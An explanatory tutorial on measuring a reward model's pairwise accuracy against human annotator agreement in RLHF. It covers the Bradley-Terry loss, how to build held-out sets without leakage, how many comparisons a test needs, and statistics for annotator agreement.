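# Measuring a reward model's pairwise accuracy against annotator agreement as the number of labelled comparisons grows

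## Reward models, pairwise accuracy and annotator agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. It suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to specify, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now used alongside training on example answers and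 reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

The policy improves only to the extent that the reward model's scores match what people want, so developers need to know how closely they match. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of human-judged pairs of responses in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Although it is simple to compute, people can easily misread it, because annotators disagree about many of the pairs and no model can match all of their judgements when those contradict each other.

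### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and one annotator's judgement of which response is better. (Papers also call annotators labelers, raters or crowdworkers.) People find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one consistently, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The reward model has to learn scores from these choices. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small layer that outputs a single score, written r, for a given prompt and response.

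The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 with a long history in ranking sports teams from their results. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

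*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula, a formula for match results, can describe annotators. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. On this reading, if A's true value is 1 higher than B's, 73 of 100 annotators drawn at random would choose A and 27 would choose B, so the model already accounts for disagreement between annotators.

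Training uses the log loss. For each comparison the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(preferred response over the other) = log(1 + exp(−gap))

The gap is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. The loss is 0.31 when the gap is 1, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the gap is −1, meaning the model scores the preferred response lower by 1. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons.

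Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and split 73 to 27. Widening the gap between the two scores beyond 1 would lower the loss on the 73 judgements but raise it by more on the 27, so the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. Minimising the loss therefore moves the model's prediction towards the actual split of opinion. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that fitting the Bradley-Terry model brings its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If some set of scores can reproduce the real probabilities, the best fit recovers those probabilities. No set of scores can do so if, for example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score and predicts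 50% for every pair.

Reward modelling also differs from sport in how often each item is compared, which explains why the number of comparisons matters so much. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by human votes, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A single result is a very poor estimate of a response's quality, so the reward model must learn which features of a text go with being preferred and apply what it learns to responses that no annotator has seen.

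### Pairwise accuracy

Developers test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which they don't use to train the model or to choose between candidate models. Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of these comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50%.

Measuring pairwise accuracy requires a rule for ties. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings of research ideas. It divides the number of correctly ordered pairs by the number of eligible pairs, and treats two ideas with the same human rating as tied. *DualEval* (2026), a work on evaluating language models, keeps only pairs with a decisive human winner. Dropping ties tends to overstate the model's accuracy because it removes pairs that people find hard to separate.

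Five invented comparisons show the calculation.

| Comparison | Score of preferred response | Score of other response | Gap | Predicted chance of the human choice | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 85% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 52% | Yes |
| 3 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 88% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 45% | No |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 62% | Yes |

The reward model orders four of the five comparisons correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Comparison 2 counts as much as comparison 3, even though the model gave the two responses in comparison 2 nearly equal scores.

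Because accuracy ignores the size of the gap, it can hide a real difference between models. Multiplying every score in the table by ten leaves accuracy at 80% but raises the average log loss from 0.44 to 0.49, mostly because the model is now more confident in its wrong prediction for comparison 4, where it gives the annotator's choice a 12% chance instead of 45%.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't test calibration. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that annotators choose the favoured response in 73% of the pairs where it predicts 73%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards, which carries usable information about how likely a prediction is to be correct. When *WildReward* (2026) discarded predictions with a gap below a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest, accuracy rose steadily as the threshold increased.

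Finally, pairwise accuracy does not measure whether scores are comparable across prompts. The losing response in comparison 5 scores 3.5, higher than the winner of any other comparison in the table, but the accuracy would be the same whether or not it is better than those winners. Ordinary training does not make scores comparable across prompts either, since adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt does not change the loss. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then compared each response's score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. For most prompts, the scores did not match the ranks as they would in a calibrated model, and the size of the mismatch varied from prompt to prompt.

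How much these omissions matter depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This is plainly true for picking the best of several candidate responses, because the top response stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the spread of the scores affects how fast the policy improves, regardless of accuracy.

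### Why accuracy needs a measure of agreement

How good a reward model's pairwise accuracy is depends on how often annotators agree with each other. Suppose a model's accuracy is 72%. If two annotators would choose the same response in 95% of the pairs, the model is missing many judgements that almost anyone would make correctly. If they would agree on only 65% of the pairs, 72% may be about as high as any model could score.

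The agreement rate separates these cases. It is the probability that two annotators independently judging the same pair choose the same response. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach against a given kind of human label. Researchers can estimate the ceiling from annotators' agreement, but it is a different number from the agreement rate.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data. Those labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. The agreement rate to compare a reward model against depends on the group of labelers, even within one project, since a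 separate group who supplied no training data agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time.

Annotator agreement also depends on the task. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of generated images, and when two of them both made a choice, they agreed 83.8% of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected three expert judgements on each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and found 71.4% agreement. Agreement in that dataset was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

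In a recent example, Lv and colleagues trained a model to write scoring criteria for each query, which a second model then applied to the reports. The resulting scores ranked the preferred report first in 65.68% of the held-out pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so this accuracy covers nearly three quarters of the distance from chance to the experts' agreement rate of 71.4%. Lv and colleagues call that rate a practical upper bound. This is a reasonable first approximation, but their held-out labels are majority votes, and the true ceiling for those may differ from the agreement rate.

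Differences in accuracy are hard to interpret without a figure for annotator agreement. In *DualEval*, the better of two reward models predicted which response people preferred in 87.5% of pairs on mathematics and 71.5% on miscellaneous prompts. The model may be worse at judging responses to miscellaneous prompts, or people may have less consistent preferences about them.

A team also can't safely use an agreement rate from another project, because the rate depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the people judging them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of how to evaluate long answers, found that annotators agreed less when the systems were close in quality, and substantially more when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems. A team should therefore measure agreement on its own held-out pairs, or on a random sample of them.

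Annotators sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that judgements of close pairs contain a lot of noise that no extra information about the annotator would remove.

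### The plot and the decisions it informs

Comparing a reward model's accuracy with annotator agreement at a single training-set size does not show whether more data would help. To find out, researchers train the same model several times on growing numbers of comparisons, test each version on the same held-out set, and plot the results. The horizontal axis gives the number of training comparisons, usually on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling has the same width, and the vertical axis gives held-out accuracy. The points form the learning curve, and a horizontal line or band marks human agreement.

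*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an early plot of this kind, and newer papers still use the form. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, plots held-out accuracy on the preference dataset MultiPref against the share of the training set used. A plot without the human line can still compare two training methods, but it can't show how much either could still improve.

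The full plot can help decide whether to collect more labels, train a larger model or improve the labels. If the curve is still climbing and is well below the human band, collecting more comparisons is the better choice, and the slope shows roughly how much they will add. If the curve has flattened well below the band, this suggests that annotators share preferences which this model fails to learn from this kind of data, so a larger model is worth trying. Once the curve reaches the band, neither more comparisons nor a larger model can raise accuracy much on that held-out set. Better labels might, and ways to get them include clearer instructions, more careful annotators and several judgements per pair.

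A flat curve can also come from poor training labels, so the plot alone doesn't show whether a larger model or better labels would help more. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which assembled tens of millions of preference pairs, adding more uncurated data brought minimal gains, while data that had passed checks by people and language models continued to help. A team that plotted only the uncurated curve might have concluded that its model was too small.

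## Building the held-out set of comparisons

Every point on a learning curve measures accuracy on the same held-out comparisons, so a flaw in that set affects the whole curve. A team has to make most of the choices below before any training, because it can't remove the effect of pairs a model has already trained on.

### Where the pairs come from

The obvious way to build the held-out set is to set aside a random part of the pool that supplies the training comparisons. Held-out accuracy then shows how well the model predicts new judgements of the same kind. This suits a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training comparisons from that pool.

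A pool may hold several kinds of pair, though. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gathered comparisons from three classes of model. About 86,000 came from a language model without RLHF, 54,000 from a system that used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, and 22,000 from policies that the team retrained roughly every week. A random split gives the held-out set the same mixture as the pool, whereas a split by date would test the reward model mostly on responses from the latest policies.

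Sometimes a team wants to test on pairs of responses from the newest policy, since the reward model will have to score that policy's responses during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on such pairs tends to be lower. When both summaries came from a policy already trained on human feedback, the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues matched the labelers' choice only 62% of the time. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored highly. They give three reasons: good responses may take more capability to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two good responses are usually close in quality. A larger model might help with the first problem and more comparisons with the second, but neither would do much about the third.

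The other option is a public benchmark, which lets teams compare their models, but a model's score depends heavily on the benchmark. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, on seven benchmarks. The model scored 79.5% on HelpSteer3 and 53.2%, barely better than guessing, on WPB. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a score of 93.1% for the same model on RewardBench, the first standard benchmark for reward models. It also compared 31 open models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on other benchmarks did not reliably improve.

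A low score on outside data may also reflect disagreement among the annotators. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other on 66.9% of those pairs. For a learning curve, it is safest to draw the main held-out set from the training pool and to plot accuracy on any newer or outside pairs as separate lines.

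### Splitting by prompt and checking for overlap

Splitting individual comparisons at random is usually wrong, because many of them are related. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. Suppose a labeler ranks A above B and B above C. If A–B and B–C go into the training set and A–C into the held-out set, a model that has memorised the order of these three responses will get the held-out comparison right.

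Reward models do memorise in this way. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. The team then treated all comparisons from one prompt as a single training example, and validation accuracy improved. The split between training and held-out data should also keep each prompt's comparisons together.

Comparisons from the same conversation also belong on the same side of the split. In the data of Bai and colleagues, a conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the crowdworker continues each time from the response they chose, so later prompts include the winners of earlier comparisons.

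Related prompts can also come from one person. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, so the team split them by user to keep any customer from appearing in both the training and validation data. They also capped each user at 200 prompts and removed prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. Stiennon and colleagues found nearly 20,000 exact duplicates in their collection of Reddit posts. It is best to look for duplicates before splitting the data, and either delete them or keep each cluster of near-copies on one side of the split.

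Leaked pairs distort a learning curve by making it steeper as well as higher. Suppose 10% of held-out pairs have a near-copy somewhere in the training pool, and the model gets a pair right 95% of the time if it has trained on the copy and 72% otherwise. Going from half the pool to all of it raises the share of held-out pairs whose copies are in the training data from about 5% to 10%. This adds about 1.2 points of accuracy through memorisation alone, slightly more than the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues measured for a doubling of their data.

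Overlap with public benchmarks is harder to prevent, since it can arise without anyone copying a test set. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected about 80,000 preference pairs from public datasets and used them to train a model that then led RewardBench. RewardBench's maintainers told them that some of the training prompts matched the benchmark's. Nathan Lambert's note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, includes the script that found the matches. The script looks for runs of 7 to 13 words that occur in both a training prompt and a benchmark prompt, and it matched 673 RewardBench prompts, 530 of them in the mathematics and programming subsets.

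Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts were generated by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and letting it fill in the user's request. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the benchmark's prompts and that the model reproduced them. Some of those prompts were already widely available, because RewardBench had taken them from a source that drew on popular training sets such as Alpaca.

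Liu and colleagues counted 5,402 prompts in their first release that overlapped with RewardBench and removed those in Magpie Ultra, which left 445. After they retrained on the cleaned data, the smaller model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them, so the evidence does not show that it helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. Their script matches only prompts, so a match doesn't mean that the model saw the benchmark's responses or labels. Such overlap was not unusual, as the same script found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K and 2,394 in Nectar, two datasets that many open reward models have used.

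A search for shared word sequences misses paraphrases, and it can miss a multiple-choice question whose options appear in a different order. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) indirectly checked the second generation of Skywork models. In a 154-item part of the benchmark JudgeBench, the prompt tells the model being judged to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect whether an answer is correct. Four Skywork models of similar size lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The flagship, trained on the most data, lost 13.6 points, or about 21 items, and fell below another Skywork model that it had outscored. This is good evidence that the flagship had adapted to the benchmark's format. Wang calls contamination possible but unproven. The evidence for it is weaker because choosing training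 data for its effect on benchmark scores could produce the same pattern.

Fresh prompts are a better defence than filtering. *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. Part of that drop comes from a harder task, picking the best of several responses instead of the better of two. Wang, Wang and colleagues used only benchmarks released within the month before their base model, so the base model is unlikely to have trained on them. A team with its own annotators can go further by collecting held-out prompts after the base model's release and never publishing them.

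### Holding out annotators

Splitting the data by prompt can leave the same annotators in both the training and held-out sets. This matters when a few annotators label most of the comparisons, as they often do. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected. A reward model trained on such data could learn those workers' habits, such as a liking for bullet points, which would raise its accuracy on held-out comparisons labelled by the same people.

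The InstructGPT team measured how much a reward model benefits from being tested on the same labelers it was trained on. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgements of four, and tested it on the fifth. They held out each group in turn and used three random seeds. The models predicted the held-out labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9), against 72.4% (±0.4) for labelers whose judgements they had trained on. The difference of 2.8 points is larger than the margins of error, but the models kept nearly nine tenths of their advantage over guessing, so most of what they had learned was common to the labelers.

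The test probably understates the gap between a team's annotators and its users. OpenAI hired these labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers, using a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons, so the five groups were more alike than five groups of customers would be.

Whether to hold out annotators depends on what the curve is for. A split by prompt is enough to decide whether more labels from the current team would help. Measuring how well the model predicts the preferences of new annotators requires leaving some annotators out of the training data, and the agreement rate must then include those annotators.

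Holding out both prompts and annotators wastes data if a team does it after collection. Suppose each annotator's work is spread evenly over the prompts, and the team sets aside 10% of the prompts and 20% of the annotators. Only 2% of the comparisons pair a held-out prompt with a held-out annotator. Another 18% pair a training prompt with a held-out annotator, so they can't be used for training or testing. The team wastes less data if it plans ahead and asks a few annotators to label only held-out prompts. If regular annotators label the same pairs, the team also gets the repeated judgements it needs to measure agreement.

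### Ties and weak preferences

A team's rule for ties can also cover weak preferences, because many labelling forms ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response. Bai and colleagues excluded ties and kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. Stiennon and colleagues used a stricter rule when choosing between reward models. Their labelers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the team counted only labels above a threshold. They worked out the threshold separately for each labeler, so that above it they expected that person to agree with the researchers 80% of the time.

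Filters like these raise both the annotators' agreement rate and the model's accuracy. An invented example shows what goes wrong if a team applies the filters when measuring only one of the two.

| Pairs | Share of the set | Reward model's accuracy | Annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Weak preference | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| All pairs | 100% | 71.1% | 72.5% |

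The model's accuracy is slightly below the annotators' agreement rate, both on all the pairs and on the clear pairs alone. But a team that compares accuracy on the clear pairs (78%) with agreement on all the pairs (72.5%) will wrongly conclude that its model predicts an annotator's choices better than another annotator does. Accuracy and agreement therefore have to come from the same filtered pairs.

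The comparison also depends on whose confidence the filter uses. A reward model is usually tested against one annotator per pair, so that person's stated preference decides whether the pair stays. But when Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between labelers and researchers, they dropped a comparison if either person was indifferent. This removes more close pairs than filtering on one person would, which makes the human figure a little too high to compare with the model's. A team can avoid the mismatch by filtering on the first annotator's confidence and then requiring the second to choose a response for every remaining pair.

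A filter that suits the held-out set may not suit the training set. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. The simplest approach is to leave the training set unfiltered, record the strength of each preference, and report held-out accuracy both with and without the weak preferences.

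### Development and test sets

If the held-out comparisons are used to make choices about training, they no longer provide a fair test of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, because the order of the data and the starting values of the scoring layer both affected the results. They chose the best model using a development portion of the validation data. They also set aside 1,913 articles for model selection and excluded them from their reported evaluations.

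Skipping this step can introduce a bias as large as the effects a learning curve is meant to show. If ten seeds produce reward models with the same true accuracy, and any two of the models disagree on 21% of pairs, the model that scores best on 500 pairs will score about 2 points above its true accuracy by chance. A team that picks the best of ten seeds at the largest training size but runs only one seed at each smaller size will get a curve that rises at the end even if the extra data did nothing.

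*Skywork-Reward-V2* shows how a carefully labelled set can become a development set. Its pipeline uses human-verified "gold" comparisons to choose the best checkpoint in each round. It also finds the gold comparisons that the current model gets wrong, searches a larger pool for similar pairs to add to the training data, and shows gold examples to the language models that label those pairs. These uses are sensible, but they mean that accuracy on the gold set no longer estimates accuracy on new comparisons. The paper measures its final models on outside benchmarks instead.

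For a learning curve, the team should use the development set to choose the learning rate, stopping point and checkpoint at every training size, with the same tuning effort at each. The team then scores all the finished models on the test set in a single session. If the team makes further changes based on the results, the test set has become a second development set, and the next curve needs new test pairs.

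### How many comparisons to hold out

If a model's true accuracy is p and the test uses n independent comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 72% accuracy and 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. Four times as many comparisons halve the standard error. Bai and colleagues compared researchers, crowdworkers and a reward model on about 320 test comparisons. They found that the model's accuracy was several points lower on these than on the full test set, and suspected a poor subsample. Chance may explain the difference, since the standard error with 320 comparisons is about 2.5 points.

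The gain from one training size to the next is harder to measure than a single accuracy, because it is small. It helps a great deal to score both models on the same pairs. Most pairs then carry no information about the gain, since the two models are both right or both wrong. The evidence lies in the pairs on which only one of them is right. Write d for the share of such pairs. If the new model alone is right on 11.05% of pairs and the old model alone on 9.95%, then d is 21% and the gain is 1.1 points. For small gains, the standard error of the gain is close to √(d / n). (McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results of this kind, rests on the same counts.)

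To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 for the 80% chance. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and rearranging gives the number of pairs:

n = 7.84 × d / gain²

Detecting a gain of 1.1 points takes about 13,600 pairs if the models differ on 21% of them, and about 6,500 if they differ on 10%. Testing each model on a separate set would take about 26,000 pairs per model. A team can estimate the disagreement rate, d, on its development set. It is usually smaller when both models start from the same base model and the larger training set contains the smaller one.

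| Held-out pairs | Standard error of one accuracy (at 72%) | Smallest detectable gain, d = 21% | Smallest detectable gain, d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 4.7 points | 13.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 500 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 6,500 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 13,600 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Few projects can spare 13,600 comparisons for a test set. That is about a fifth of the whole public dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, which has 64,832. A smaller set can still detect the gain over several doublings. If each of three doublings adds 1.1 points, the two ends of the curve differ by 3.3 points, and detecting that difference takes only about 1,500 pairs at the same d. A set of 2,000 is therefore enough to show that a curve is rising, but not whether the last doubling helped.

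These formulas assume independent comparisons, and several comparisons from one prompt are not independent. If a model misjudges one response in a ranking of nine, it may get many of that response's eight comparisons wrong together. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of comparisons per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the results of two comparisons from the same prompt. With four comparisons per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the factor is 1.6, and 2,000 comparisons carry as much information as 1,250 independent ones. With 36 comparisons per ranking and the same correlation the factor is 8, so a full ranking of nine responses is worth between four and five independent comparisons.

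A team doesn't need to guess the correlation. It can calculate a clustered standard error from the data, by adding up the deviations from the mean within each prompt before squaring them:

clustered standard error = √(sum over prompts of (sum of deviations within the prompt)²) / n

The deviation is 1 − p for a comparison the model gets right and −p for one it gets wrong, where p is now the measured accuracy. The same formula works for the gain between two models, using the difference between their results on each comparison. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples whole prompts with replacement and measures how much the recomputed accuracy varies, gives a similar answer.

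The clusters should be as large as the groups that share something important. InstructGPT's validation set for reward models had 17,887 prompts and more than 100,000 comparisons, which is large by the standards of the table. But the customers in it supplied about 28 prompts each on average, so there were only roughly 500 customers. If one customer's prompts resemble each other, the set provides less information about new customers than the same number of independent comparisons would. When labels are the main cost, it is therefore better to collect one comparison on each of many prompts than many comparisons on a few.

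Some held-out sets are very small because expert judgements are expensive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only labels given with "strong" confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of them, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. These models were prompted to act as judges and had no training on such comparisons, but their accuracy is calculated in the same way as a reward model's.

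At 60% accuracy on 92 pairs, the standard error is 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The experienced researchers' 77% is well above that range, which supports Baig and colleagues' finding that models judge proposals less well than experienced researchers do. But the result barely distinguishes the best model from chance. The set is also far too small to trace gradual improvement from one model to the next. If two models differed on 21% of the pairs, 92 pairs could reliably distinguish them only if one were about 13 points better (first row of the table).

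## Measuring how often annotators agree

Testing a reward model takes one label per held-out pair, but measuring agreement takes at least two, from annotators who judged the pair independently. A team therefore has to pay to have some pairs labelled more than once. The agreement rate is useful only if the repeated labels come from the same process as the labels used for training and testing.

### Collecting repeated judgements

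The team draws a random sample of the held-out pairs and sends each to several annotators. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) sent 5% of its queries to five labelers each. Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool.

The sample has to be random because pairs that already have several labels are often unusual. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, for example, the labelling company Scale AI collected queries on which several trusted labellers agreed and mixed them into freelancers' work to catch careless workers. These queries would overstate how often annotators agree, because Scale chose them for that agreement.

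Agreement should be measured with the same annotators, instructions and interface as the training labels. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, for example, first wrote down how they understood each summary without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. People who skipped this step would be doing a different task. The labelling company can matter too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* through two companies. Annotators from one company mostly reported clear preferences, while those from the other, who judged the multilingual pairs, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to be decisive, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

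Annotators' standards can drift over a long project, so it is better to spread the repeated pairs over the whole labelling period than to send them all at the end. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including the same kind of comparison, a supervised model's summary against a human-written one, in most batches. The share of labelers who preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant.

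Annotators should not discuss the sampled pairs before judging them. Stiennon and colleagues ran a chat room where labelers could talk over difficult comparisons. This is a good way to train people, but it can make agreement look higher than it is. The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 65–80% on others. The interface should also shuffle the order of the two responses separately for each annotator, so that a shared habit of choosing the first response doesn't look like agreement.

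### Calculating the agreement rate

Suppose n annotators judge a pair, a of them choose response A and b choose response B. The share of annotator pairings that agree is

agreement on the pair = [a(a − 1) + b(b − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The agreement rate is the average of this share over all the sampled pairs. Here are invented votes from five annotators, who form ten pairings:

| Pair | Votes for A | Votes for B | Agreeing pairings | Agreement |
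|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| Average | | | 7.2 | 72% |

The agreement rate is easy to confuse with the share of votes that match the majority, which is 84% in this table (21 of 25). That share is always at least as high as the agreement rate, partly because each annotator's own vote helps form the majority.

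The team bootstraps the standard error, as it does for accuracy, but here it resamples whole response pairs, each with all its votes. For the five pairs in the table, the standard error is 10.7 points. Treating the table's 50 annotator pairings as independent would give only 6.3 points, which is too low because the ten pairings for each response pair come from the same five votes. With 500 response pairs in the same proportions, the bootstrapped standard error would be 1.1 points.

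Resampling pairs still treats the annotators as fixed. If a few people cast most of the repeated votes, the standard error could understate how much the agreement rate would change with a different group. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) introduces a bootstrap that also models variation between annotators. Accounting for this variation raised p-values and increased the number of labels needed to reach significance. The method requires a persistent identifier for each annotator, which public datasets often leave out, so a team should store this identifier with every vote.

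### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who choose at random will still agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa rescales the agreement rate, A, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

kappa = (A − chance) / (1 − chance)

If annotators choose each option about equally often, chance agreement is 50% and the formula becomes

kappa = (A − 0.5) / 0.5

An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46.

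Assigning the labels A and B at random keeps the two options balanced. If A always stands for the newer model and annotators prefer that model's response 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.36. This drop is misleading because the formula treats agreement that comes from a shared preference for the better model as chance.

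Cohen's kappa assumes two annotators who both judge every item. Krippendorff's alpha suits most labelling projects better because it allows different people to judge different pairs, some pairs to have more votes than others, and labels to include ties or degrees of preference. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the team chooses how heavily each kind of disagreement counts. For the votes in the table, alpha is 0.46, while the kappa formula gives 0.44. The difference comes from alpha's small-sample correction, which disappears as the number of pairs grows.

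For two-way choices with balanced labels and complete data, kappa gives no information beyond the agreement rate. It is mainly useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of options.

### Published agreement rates

Trained annotators who compare two responses often agree about three quarters of the time. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These margins are single standard errors, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points and could easily be chance.

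Agreement between labelers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning policy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so screening can't explain why the second agreed more. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

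Agreement was much lower in Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant project, where researchers and crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time. Anthropic selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement, and largely let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. The team measured agreement on about 320 comparisons, which it also used to test its reward model. The model agreed best with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned to predict, but the largest version also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices may learn what they have in common without copying each person's mistakes, though a slight difference on 320 comparisons is weak evidence.

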